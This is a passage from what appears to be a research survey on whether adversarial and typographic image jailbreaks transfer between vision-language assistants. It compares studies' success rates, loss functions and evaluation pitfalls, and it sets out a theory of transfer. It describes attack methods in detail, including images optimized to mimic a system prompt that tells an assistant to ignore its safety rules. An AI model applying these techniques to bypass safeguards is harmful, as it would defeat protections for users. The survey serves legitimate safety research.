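| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
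| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

The images transferred best between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use Vicuna and the same type of encoder. The figures slightly overstate how well the attack transfers, because Qi and colleagues reported only the strongest of four images for each pair of models.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, attacked a version of LLaVA built on a safety-tuned Llama 2 model and judged by hand its replies to 100 new harmful requests. The model gave harmful replies 4% of the time with an ordinary photo of the Eiffel Tower and 92% of the time with an adversarial image that had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The rate fell to 64% when the perturbation was unlimited, apparently because the model would repeat the agreeable opening that the attack optimized for without going on to answer.

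Bailey and colleagues tested transfer with a different goal, which was to make the assistant reply with one exact sentence. Images optimized on LLaVA never achieved this on another assistant, BLIP-2, or vice versa. They then optimized one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA, 80.6% on InstructBLIP and 0% on BLIP-2, where the sentence became somewhat more likely but not likely enough to appear. They suggested that optimizing on more than two models might work better.

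### The test on more than 40 models

Schaeffer and colleagues tried larger ensembles and looked for conditions under which jailbreaks transfer. They mainly used Prismatic, a suite of open assistants built from different combinations of encoders and language models, and trained 18 more assistants with newer language models. This let them compare assistants that shared an encoder but not a language model, or a language model but not an encoder.

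Their loss was output-level. For a set of harmful requests, each with a harmful reply, and one or more models m, the attacker changes the image to

minimize − Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ(replyₙ | requestₙ, image)

where pₘ is the probability that model m gives the reply. Suppose a reply has a probability of 0.5 in one model and 0.1 in another. Doubling either probability lowers the loss by the same amount, 0.69. Once the first model is certain to give the reply, the attacker can gain only on the second. The loss therefore pushes the image to work on every model in the ensemble, including the most resistant.

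The requests and replies came from three datasets. AdvBench has 416 pairs for optimization and 104 for testing, and all its replies begin with "Sure". The second dataset is the same size and came from conversations in which people deliberately provoked a model into harmful replies. The researchers generated the third with Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, and it has about 60,000 pairs on 51 harmful topics.

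Claude 3 Opus rated each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and useful to someone with harmful aims), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. The percentages are therefore average scores, not attack success rates. A score of 50% could mean that every reply got a 3, or that half got a 5 and half got a 1.

When the researchers optimized an image against a single model, the attack succeeded on that model in fewer than 500 steps. This held for all 30 models they attacked, whether or not the language model had received safety training. But the images showed little or no transfer to any other model. It made no difference whether the two models shared an encoder or a language model, which dataset the researchers used, or whether the image started as random noise or a photo.

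Attacking more models at once didn't improve transfer either. The researchers optimized one image for each of three eight-model ensembles. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble, even on requests not used to optimize it, but failed on every model outside that ensemble. In the misperception tests on commercial assistants, by contrast, using several encoders was one of the most reliable ways to improve transfer.

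Surprisingly, jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that an image has so many adjustable pixel values that an attacker can fit it to all eight without finding a weakness that other models share. Such weaknesses do exist, because when Gupta and colleagues later attacked 16 Prismatic models with optimized text and no image, some of the jailbreaks transferred.

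Strong refusals can't explain why the attacks failed to transfer. Some of the Prismatic assistants use a safety-tuned language model, but nobody had safety-tuned the finished assistants, and several gave harmful replies fairly often without an attack. Jailbreak images optimized on another model still didn't make them noticeably more harmful.

### Transfer between near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues next tried to make transfer as easy as possible. They used assistants that started from the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and the same random values in the connector, and that differed in only one detail of their later training. The attacked model had trained for one epoch, or one pass through its training data.

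| Surrogate | Target model | Score without attack | Score with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The attacked model itself | – | about 87.5% |
| One model | Same training data plus one or two more datasets | about 15% | 40–60% |
| One model | The same model after three epochs | about 30% | about 40% |
| One model | Same components, trained in two stages | – | No transfer |
| Eight near-copies | A ninth near-copy, trained in one stage | – | Close to the maximum |

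Extra training data weakened the jailbreak but didn't remove it. Further training on the same data weakened it gradually. The image worked best on the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs, less well at two and least well at three. The ten-point rise in jailbreak rate at three epochs is weak evidence of transfer, because Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates vary by about ten points in either direction through random sampling alone.

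The failure with two-stage training is more informative about the cause. In one-stage training, the connector and the language model learn together from the start, whereas in two-stage training, LLaVA's method, the connector first learns alone. Jailbreaks optimized on the one-stage model didn't transfer to the two-stage model at all, even though both models started from identical parts.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the first stage in effect gives the connector a different starting point. They conclude that how visual features enter the language model plays a critical role in transfer. This would also explain why sharing an encoder didn't help in the main tests, where the assistants still had different connectors.

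Larger ensembles did help when the surrogates were near-copies of the target. To attack the checkpoint at 1.25 epochs, for example, the researchers could optimize an image on the checkpoints at 1 and 1.5 epochs. Results improved as the number of surrogates rose from one to two to eight, and with eight the scores came close to the maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception, resisting even an image optimized on the eight other models.

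This method requires several models that differ from the target only in small details of training. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial assistant has such models for it. The method is more realistic against a product built by lightly retraining a public model, because an attacker can download the same model and make similar variants.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing resources to try more sophisticated attacks, and they write that a different way of optimizing the images might have changed the results significantly.

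### A disputed claim of transfer

Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that jailbreak images optimized on three versions of MiniGPT-4 transferred to four other open assistants. Schaeffer and colleagues later found several reasons to doubt this claim.

Niu and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it did not begin with one of a fixed list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", so nonsense counted as a jailbreak. They did not report how often the assistants refused without an attack. Their success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw from their own models with no adversarial image.

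In one published example, LLaVA wrote a fake news story about a political candidate when given the adversarial image. Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request with no image and got almost the same story. The adversarial image might still have jailbroken some of the other assistants, but the published figures can't show this without the rate at which those assistants comply when there is no attack.

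### An independent test on early-fusion models

Adapter-based assistants might resist transfer because each has its own connector. Rando and colleagues tested Chameleon, which uses an early-fusion design instead. They attacked the 7-billion-parameter version by optimizing images to raise the probability that the reply would open agreeably. They optimized each universal image on up to 20 requests and tested it on 80 others, using the same two judge models as in their no-attack test.

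They then tried the images on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon and on a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Llama 3. For comparison, they used GCG, which searches for a string of text to add to the request. The table gives the results for the best image and the GCG string optimized on ten requests.

| Attack | Chameleon-7B (surrogate) | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
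| Image | 72.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Text (GCG) | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the number of successful requests with the image and with no attack differed by only one out of 80. None of the other universal images did better on either target. The text attack transferred much better to LLaVA-1.6, but not reliably, since a string optimized on 20 requests succeeded only 7.5% of the time.

The best images against Chameleon came from an attack that replaced the model's rounding step with a smooth approximation and sent the approximation's output directly to the language model. When Rando and colleagues restored the normal rounding, the success rate of images made this way for single requests fell to 0%, even on the 7-billion-parameter model. These images' failure on the larger Chameleon is therefore weak evidence about transfer.

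Images from a second version of the attack, which approximates the choice of tokens, are a fairer test. Its single-request images still worked 47.5% of the time with normal rounding, but they also had a 0% success rate on the larger Chameleon. That model may simply be a hard target, because it refused 98.8% of the harmful requests without any attack.

### Tests from 2026

Two studies from late 2026 tested transfer with output-level losses, but on agent hijacking rather than jailbreaks. In these attacks, an AI agent working on a user's behalf comes across an image made to divert it from its task. The user's request is harmless, so it doesn't help the attack.

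Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, attacked agents that browse websites. They altered one picture on a page, such as a product photo, to make the agent click that item instead of the one it would otherwise choose. The budget was 16/255, and the loss covered only the part of the model's reply that determines the click. They kept only tasks in which the agent had chosen another item without the attack, so the no-attack rate is 0%.

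The images transferred well between related models, such as successive versions of one model or variants fine-tuned from it. Success rates on six such targets ranged from 81.2% to 93.5%. An image optimized on Phi-3 Vision, for example, worked 88.3% of the time on Phi-3.5 Vision. Success rates between unrelated designs ranged from 4.5% to 23.8%. The same Phi-3 image worked 15% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 and 4.5% of the time on LLaVA-1.5.

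This result fits the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues found, but the related models here were less alike than the near-copies they tested. A click may transfer more easily than a jailbreak because the model only has to choose one item from a short list. On the unrelated models, the attacker's click became more likely in every case, but the model usually still didn't choose it. Bailey and colleagues saw the same partial effect on BLIP-2. Most of the models in these transfer tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the study is better evidence about the pattern than about current assistants.

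*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer targets. One of its baselines optimized an image, with no limit on the changes, using three small open models as surrogates, two from the Qwen family and one from InternVL. The goal was to make the surrogates produce an exact harmful output when the user asked an ordinary question about a document. The agent had to reveal private information in one test and call a software tool with exactly the attacker's settings in the other.

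The attack failed on all 100 tasks in each test. The targets were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three larger open models. Two of the open models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, belong to the same generations as two of the surrogates, so attacking a model from the same family does not guarantee transfer. However, the attack had to produce an exact tool call, and a single wrong character counted as a failure. This is a stricter goal than a jailbreak, which can succeed with many different replies.

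### The role of the output-level loss

All these jailbreak tests used output-level losses, so they don't show whether a feature-level loss would transfer better. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures partly to the usual loss and report that jailbreaks transferred after they changed it.

The results with shared encoders weaken the case for matching features across several encoders, at least for jailbreaks. Many of the pairs of assistants that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had the same encoder, and the training they describe changes only the connector and the language model. An adversarial image would then give both assistants the same encoder features, yet it jailbroke one and not the other. Matching encoder features is therefore not enough for a jailbreak to transfer, because the features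 must also have the same effect on two different language models after passing through two different connectors.

Developers train every connector to help its language model describe pictures correctly, but no similar training makes different connectors treat features that happen to prevent a refusal the same way. A feature-level jailbreak might still transfer if its features represented something recognizable, such as written instructions, that many assistants would interpret the same way.

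The little direct evidence on this possibility is mostly negative. Bailey and colleagues mention that they could not make an image's vectors match those of a text, even with access to the model. Chen and colleagues also tested CoTTA, a feature-level attack that matches an image's features to those of a picture of the attacker's written instruction. It succeeded at most 1% of the time in the private-information test. In the tool test it reached 10% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the output-level ensemble scored 0%, but it never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. CoTTA could use only low-resolution images, which may have made it less effective.

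## Jailbreak attacks designed to transfer

Several teams have built jailbreak images to work on assistants other than the surrogate. Some transfer well between open assistants, but most raise success rates little or not at all on the commercial models of 2025. The attacks with higher success rates on newer commercial models either use images that the model can read or are refined using the target model's replies. These attacks don't rely on matching encoder features.

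### Matching features in the vision encoder

*Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2024) introduced an attack that splits a harmful request between the text and the image. The text asks a vague question, harmless on its own, about whatever the image shows. The image looks innocent, but the attacker has optimized it until its CLIP vectors nearly match those of a forbidden subject. To do this, the attacker minimizes the same feature distance that Inkawhich and colleagues used on classifiers, which requires only the encoder.

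Shayegani and colleagues made images whose vectors matched those of four kinds of target: a written phrase, a picture of the written words, a picture of the object, and a picture of both. Images matched to any of the three picture targets jailbroke the assistants far more often than images matched to the written phrase. This is consistent with the finding that Bailey and colleagues could not make an image's vectors match those of a text. Presumably an image can imitate another image's features more closely than a sentence's.

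The tests ran 6,400 queries on two assistants, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, but used only 64 attack images and repeated each combination of image and wording 25 times. The study is also a weak test of transfer because CLIP is LLaVA's own encoder, so only the connector and the language model were new to the attack.

This method jailbreaks an assistant by making it misperceive a harmless picture as containing a forbidden object, which the accompanying question refers to. The attacker can therefore use a photo of that object as a target, whereas most jailbreaks have no such target. Feature-level images can make commercial assistants misperceive a picture, so the method might work on them too. But it would presumably fail on any assistant that refuses the same question when the user attaches an actual picture of the forbidden object.

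In *Multi-Faceted Attack* (AAAI 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tried to encode an instruction in the image instead of an object. They maximized the cosine similarity between the image's vectors, measured after the connector, and the vectors of a written instruction. The instruction imitates a system prompt, the standing orders a developer gives an assistant, and tells the assistant to ignore its safety rules. The full attack also rewords the request and tries to mislead content filters.

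They optimized one image on MiniGPT-4's encoder and tested it, without the other two parts of the attack, on six open assistants. They used the same 40 requests as Qi and colleagues, and people judged the replies.

| Assistant | No attack | Image alone |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (surrogate) | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.5% | 50.0% |
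| NVLM-D-72B | 5.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| *Average without the surrogate* | 14.5% | 53.5% |

Yang and colleagues report an average of 59.6%, which includes the surrogate. Excluding the surrogate, the image still adds 39 points, which is the best evidence so far that a feature-level jailbreak can transfer. The image's features represent a written instruction, which may be why it worked when the images of Schaeffer and colleagues failed. However, the gain on Llama 3.2 Vision is only three requests out of 40.

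The full attack succeeded 52.8% of the time on commercial assistants, but it combined the image with a reworded request and filter evasion, so the image's own effect on these assistants is unknown.

### Regularizing layer features

Lin and colleagues kept an output-level loss and changed how the attacker searches for an image. They developed their method, FORCE, after analyzing ordinary jailbreak images made with PGD on LLaVA-1.5. Very small changes to the model's weights stopped these images from working. A different assistant has very different weights, so an image that stops working after a small change is unlikely to transfer.

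To find where the fragility arises, Lin and colleagues mixed the features of a jailbreak image with those of an ordinary photo at one layer at a time:

(1 − μ) · f(jailbreak image) + μ · f(ordinary photo)

At layer 31, the jailbreak still worked when the ordinary photo made up 40% of the mixture, but at layer 11 it failed when the photo made up 10% or more. Lin and colleagues conclude that the attack relies on model-specific features in the early layers. The difference could also arise because a change at layer 11 passes through 20 more layers than a change at layer 31 and has more opportunity to grow.

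The features in this analysis depend on the user's text as well as the image, so "layer" here means a layer of the language model. An attacker who has only the vision encoder could not use the method.

FORCE makes slightly altered copies of the image and adds a penalty for each copy:

Σ λₗ · (loss on the copy) / (squared feature distance at layer l)

The sum runs over the layers, and the weight λₗ shrinks to zero by the middle of the network. The penalty is small when a copy still jailbreaks the model even though its features are quite different. For example, if the loss on a copy is 0.2, a squared distance of 1 gives a penalty of 0.2 and a squared distance of 4 gives 0.05 (before weighting). The attacker thus looks for an image surrounded by other working jailbreaks. A second component weakens fine-grained patterns in the perturbation, because Lin and colleagues found that the attack relied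 increasingly on them as optimization continued.

They tested the components on Idefics3, an open assistant, with 100 harmful requests and up to 100 different images per request:

| Version | Success on Idefics3 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 53% |
| With layer regularization | 55% |
| With frequency correction | 59% |
| With both | 64% |

Layer regularization alone gained two requests out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. It gained five when added to the frequency correction, so it may help in combination, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on it.

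DI, an older technique, did nearly as well. It relies on random resizing and padding and uses no loss on the features. The next comparison has the same 100 requests and the same limit on tries.

| Target | PGD | PGD with DI | FORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| InstructBLIP | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| Idefics3 | 53% | 62% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1% | 2% | 2% |

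DI provides about three quarters of FORCE's average gain over PGD. Similarly, in the classifier benchmarks, a loss on the features added little when the augmentation was good.

Neither technique succeeds often against commercial models. With a single try per request, FORCE succeeded on 2% of requests with GPT-5, 3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and none with Claude Sonnet 4. With 100 tries on the same requests, it reached 2%, 10% and 2% respectively, compared with 1%, 10% and 1% for PGD. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% on commercial models across their tests, but this figure is relative, so a rise from one successful request to two counts as a 100% improvement.

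They suggest that FORCE works poorly on early-fusion and commercial models because these convert images into tokens, leaving few pixel changes that an attack can exploit. That doesn't explain the 2% on Llama 3.2 Vision, which has a separate vision encoder much like LLaVA's.

### Constraining the image and loosening the target

UltraBreak, the attack by Cui and colleagues, uses a single surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and one universal image for all requests. The image does not have to look ordinary, and the attack does not try to match or spread out image features.

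During optimization, the attacker randomly moves, rotates and rescales the image, so that only patterns that survive these changes are useful. The attacker also discourages isolated pixel values with a smoothness penalty, similar to the one Zhou and colleagues used on convolutional networks.

UltraBreak also relaxes the goal. The usual output-level loss rewards only the exact words of a chosen reply, while UltraBreak rewards words with similar meanings. The attacker multiplies each possible next word's vector by its probability, adds up the results, and compares the sum with the vector of the intended word:

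loss = 1 − cos(Σ p(word) · v(word), v(intended word))

Suppose that the intended word is "cat", with the vector (1, 0), and that "kitten" has the vector (0.9, 0.4) and "car" has (0, 1). If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 and "kitten" 0.9, the loss is 0.07. If it gives the 0.9 to "car", the loss is 0.89. The usual loss would be 2.30 in both cases, because it considers only the 0.1 for "cat". (The full version also compares each position with later words of the reply.)

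This attack involves word vectors, but it is an output-level attack rather than a feature-level one because the attacker computes the loss from the model's probabilities for its reply.

Cui and colleagues tested the attack on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests from which they kept 315. Besides adding an image, UltraBreak changes the wording of the request. To find the image's own contribution, one must therefore compare the full attack with the changed wording alone:

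| Target | Original request | Changed wording, no image | Changed wording and image | Added by the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 51.1% | 72.7% | +21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3% | 12.4% | 60.3% | +47.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 92.1% | 88.3% | −3.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 46.0% | 7.6% | 66.0% | +58.4 |
| *Average* | 40.9% | 40.8% | 71.8% | +31.0 |

The text alone thus accounts for 40.8 points of the headline 71.8%, and the image adds 31. Results also differ widely between models. LLaVA-1.6 is so weakly aligned that it answers most of these requests without an attack, and the image makes it slightly less compliant. Including this model raises the average success rate but lowers the apparent contribution of the image. For the other three models, success averages 23.7% with text alone and 66.4% with the image added.

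The changed wording makes GLM-4.1V much more cautious, the opposite of its effect on Qwen-VL-Chat. The image's measured effect on GLM-4.1V is therefore 58 points relative to the changed wording but only 20 relative to the original request. The first comparison is more useful to a researcher studying the image, and the second to an attacker.

Both halves of the method raise average success. Removing the constraints on the image lowers it from 71.8% to 52.0%, although the attack on the surrogate becomes stronger. Replacing the looser loss with the usual exact-word loss lowers it to 55.8%.

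On three small commercial models, UltraBreak averaged 32.3%, compared with 20.0% when Cui and colleagues sent the requests without an attack:

| Model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| *Average* | 20.0% | 32.3% |

The whole attack added 12 points, but Cui and colleagues did not separate the image's effect from the wording's here. They had also left out the most harmful requests. Larger models showed little or no gain. GPT-5 went from 24% with no attack to 26% with UltraBreak, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 30% to 20%. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the small size of their surrogate, because in their tests on Qwen models, attacks built on larger surrogates transferred better and larger targets resisted better.

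### Learning from the target's replies

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success on recent commercial models. Its attack applies an output-level loss to a curve of images instead of one image. The attacker first makes two jailbreak images on the surrogate, then optimizes a curved path between them so that every image on the path also works. In one test on the surrogate, all 21 images sampled from such a curve succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 along a straight line between the same two images.

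Transfer depends on two small classifiers, which the attacker trains for each target on that model's responses to earlier jailbreak images. One predicts whether the target will answer or refuse, and the other predicts whether an answer will be harmful. The attacker then favors images that the classifiers predict will get a harmful answer.

The surrogate was Qwen3-VL-8B, and GPT-6 judged the replies. On InternVL3.5-8B, the attack succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% for plain text. Success fell to 39.3% without the classifier that predicts refusals. The attacker has no access to the target's internals but has already learned a good deal from its behavior, so this is not transfer in the strict sense.

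The attack succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep, an older attack that puts the request into the image as readable text, succeeded 17.3% and 19.7% of the time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give no plain-text rate for these two models, so FigStep is the only available baseline, but a lead of about 25 points over it is still substantial.

FORCE did much better in the same study than in Lin and colleagues' tests. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the surrogate, it succeeded 66.1% of the time on InternVL3.5 and 74.6% on Gemma 3 12B, about four points below the new attack on each. In Lin and colleagues' tests, which allowed up to 100 tries, it reached between 3% and 28% on Qwen2.5-VL, depending on the set of requests. The two studies used different surrogates, requests and judges, and it isn't clear which of these explains the gap.

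### Tries, judges and requests

The number of tries can turn a rare failure into a high success rate. If an assistant gives a harmful reply with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, this is 63% after 100 tries. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand would count an attack as successful on about 9.5% of requests after 100 tries, even if every reply were harmless. This makes FORCE's 10% on Gemini 2.5 Pro hard to interpret, because Lin and colleagues don't report how often 100 tries with an ordinary image would succeed.

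In practice, tries are not independent. FORCE succeeded on 42% of requests with Idefics3 on a single try, but on only 64% within 100 tries. Independent tries at the single-try rate would have brought success close to 100% long before the hundredth. Some requests evidently succeed easily while others almost never do, so extra tries help most on the requests in between.

The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Yang and colleagues had both people and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the same attacks. HIMRD, a baseline that splits a harmful request between the image and the text, had an average success rate of 56.3% according to Llama Guard and 22.4% according to people. Qi and colleagues' optimized image averaged 15.0% according to Llama Guard and 25.4% according to people. On LLaVA-1.5, the image's success rate was 30% according to Llama Guard and 85%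 according to people.

It can also be unclear whether a particular reply is harmful. For example, one of the successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 that Lin and colleagues published used a question about poisoning a bird. The assistant treated it as a question about lawful pest control, recommended licensed professionals and suggested alternatives to poison.

Measured success rates depend on the choice of requests as much as on the judge. Cui and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used the same judge model, from a benchmark called HarmBench, though Lin and colleagues also required that the reply contain no standard refusal phrase. Yet GPT-5 gave "harmful" replies to 24% of requests with no attack in one study and to at most 2% under a single-try attack in the other. Many benchmarks include requests that a responsible assistant might answer. Cui and colleagues dropped SafeBench's questions on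 law, finance and health for this reason, while the *Jailbreak Connectivity* average includes such categories. On GPT-5.6, the *Jailbreak Connectivity* attack scored 59.8% on financial advice and 56.1% on legal opinions, but 20.6% on illegal activity. FigStep scored 4.5% on illegal activity, so the newer attack also leads outside the doubtful categories.

A weak baseline can make a new attack look better than it is. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the image optimized with Qi and colleagues' method succeeded on less than 1% of SafeBench requests against its own surrogate model, while the original requests succeeded 18.4% of the time on that model. Because the image didn't work on the model it was made for, it can't be a fair test of transfer.

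*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) made an early claim of transfer, but the no-attack rate is missing here too, which is one reason to doubt the claim.

### Images that models can read

UltraBreak's optimized image has no visible structure without the constraints. Text-like patterns begin to appear when random transformations are added, and the smoothness penalty makes them clearer. Cui and colleagues argue that these patterns transfer because developers train most assistants to read text in images. They did not test text-like and other patterns separately, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the results of attacks that use real text.

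Typographic jailbreaks such as FigStep put part or all of the harmful request into the image as text. They need no surrogate or gradient, because any assistant that can read text in images will understand the same words. On SafeBench, FigStep averaged 66.5% on the five open models other than UltraBreak's surrogate, compared with 71.1% for UltraBreak, and it beat UltraBreak on two of them. But FigStep needs a new image for every request, while UltraBreak uses one image for all of them.

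Meaning that every model can read does not guarantee that every model will comply. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested FigStep on six recent models, using harmful requests from HarmBench:

| Model | One try | Five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | 11.3% |
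| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 3.8% |

Three language models judged each reply and agreed unanimously 84.3% of the time. They disagreed most often about whether the assistant had complied or misunderstood the task, and very rarely about whether it had refused or fully complied.

Azulay and colleagues also paired their own attacks with text-only versions, which most studies don't do. In one attack, the image contains the request written in a code of symbols, along with the key. With five tries, this succeeded on 40.9% of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for a similar code in plain text. On the other five models, the two versions' success rates were within about eight points of each other, so most of the attack's success on these models comes from the code rather than the image. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, complied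 with 97.5% of the requests in the image and 89.3% in the text.

Readable images can also transfer after an attacker tunes them on a surrogate. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking*, filled images with dense text and pictures and searched for the layout and wording that made an open model least certain of its first word. They did not optimize individual pixels. The versions tuned on Qwen2-VL worked about as well on three other models as the versions tuned on those models themselves:

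| Target | Tuned on Qwen2-VL | Tuned on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 88.1% | 87.4% |

The images tuned on Qwen2-VL also succeeded 82.8% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini and 76.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pixel attacks, by contrast, almost always succeed on the surrogate model but far less often on other models.

These rates are for the image together with an elaborate text prompt, so they don't show how much the image contributes. The judge was Llama Guard 3, which in Yang and colleagues' study had counted some attacks of this type as successful far more often than people did. But a second judge, which scores how specific and useful a harmful reply is, also gave high scores, from 0.74 to 0.83 out of 1 on the two models tested.

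### Feature-level and output-level losses compared

None of these studies compares a feature-level and an output-level jailbreak loss under equal conditions. The closest comparison comes from two separate experiments by Yang and colleagues, which both used human judges and the same 40 requests. On the five assistants other than MiniGPT-4, their encoder-targeted image averaged 53.5%, and the output-level image made with Qi and colleagues' method averaged 45.5%. The encoder-targeted image did better on three of the five, including mPLUG-Owl2 (85.0% against 37.5%), while the output-level image did better on the other two, including LLaVA-1.5 (85.0% against 50.0%).

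The results are too mixed to favor either loss, and the experiments were not designed to compare them. One image imitates a written instruction and the other makes harmful sentences more likely, so any difference could come from the content rather than the level of the loss. FORCE's test on Idefics3 is better controlled, using the same surrogate, requests and number of tries throughout. But it measures the effect of adding a layer penalty to an output-level loss, and the penalty made a difference of two requests out of 100.

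A fair test would compare the two losses using the same surrogate, perturbation budget, computation, accompanying text and intended behavior. It would also need an ordinary image as a control, with the same number of tries, and target models that usually refuse the requests. With only 40 requests per model, a difference of ten percentage points would be only four replies.

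## Mathematical explanations of when attacks transfer

An image altered to make one assistant misperceive it often has the same effect on others, but an image that jailbreaks one assistant rarely jailbreaks another. Gupta and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why the jailbreaks don't transfer. They prove that, for a pair of simple networks, a change to the input transfers perfectly while a change to the activations almost never does. They argue that an image acts on a language model as a change to its activations.

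### Two networks that compute the same function

The proof starts with the network f(x) = w · φ(x), which computes features φ(x) from an image x and multiplies them by weights w. A second network has the features and weights

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x),  w̃ = Qᵀw

where Q is an invertible matrix. The second network holds the same information in a different arrangement, and its output is the same for every image because Q cancels:

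w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

A pixel change replaces x with x + δ on both sides of this equation. Q still cancels, so the attack does exactly the same damage to both networks. In a direct activation attack, the attacker adds δ after the features have been computed, where there is no Q⁻¹ to cancel Q:

w̃ · (φ̃(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · Qδ

The effect on the first network was w · δ, so the attack transfers in full only if w · Qδ equals w · δ, which is not the case for an arbitrary Q.

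Suppose the first network has weights w = (2, 1) and an image has the features (3, 4), so the output is 10. If Q is a quarter turn, the second network has features (4, −3) and weights (1, −2), and its output is also 10. Adding (−2, −1) to the first network's features lowers its output to 5. Adding the same numbers to the second network's features leaves its output at 10, because 1·(−2) + (−2)·(−1) = 0. But a pixel change that moved the first network's features to (1, 3) would move the second's to (3, −1), and both outputs would fall to 5.

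Pixel changes transfer perfectly here because the two networks are assumed to give the same output for every possible image, including adversarial ones. This is a strong assumption, since real classifiers give the same output mainly on ordinary photos. The result is more informative about activation changes, which fail to transfer even between networks that give the same output for every image.

### A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions

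To find out how badly they fail, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation (possibly with a reflection). The attacker makes the most damaging activation change of a given size, which points along w. The transfer ratio R is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and a randomly rotated copy of it. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so R is usually close to zero. For H dimensions, its average size and the chance that it reaches some value t are

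average |R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have 4,096 dimensions. The average size of R is then about 0.012, so an attack that moves the first network's output by 10 would typically move the second's by 0.12, and half the time in the wrong direction. The chance that R reaches 0.1 in either direction is at most 2 · exp(−20.5), or about 2.6 in a billion. Quadrupling the number of dimensions only halves the average size of R, but the chance of a large R shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added.

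Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, so these figures apply to an idealized case. They tested the prediction on several kinds of real model.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

The classifier test used ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Each attack was a single change, optimized on one or more surrogate networks, that was meant to make a network assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. Pixel changes worked about as well on the other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. Activation changes worked on the surrogates but seldom on the other networks, whether there was one surrogate or seven. Activation changes at the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks have diverged less there.

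The limits on the changes ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values were between 0 and 1, as is usual, even the smallest limit was about four times the common budget of 16/255, which would have made pixel attacks easier to transfer.

For language models, the activation attack was a soft prompt, a set of 80 vectors that the attacker optimizes and places directly before the request, in place of written words. Gupta and colleagues optimized soft prompts on eight models and tried each on independently developed models with vectors of the same length, where they almost never worked. Results also varied widely between random seeds on the models the prompts were optimized for, which weakens this test somewhat.

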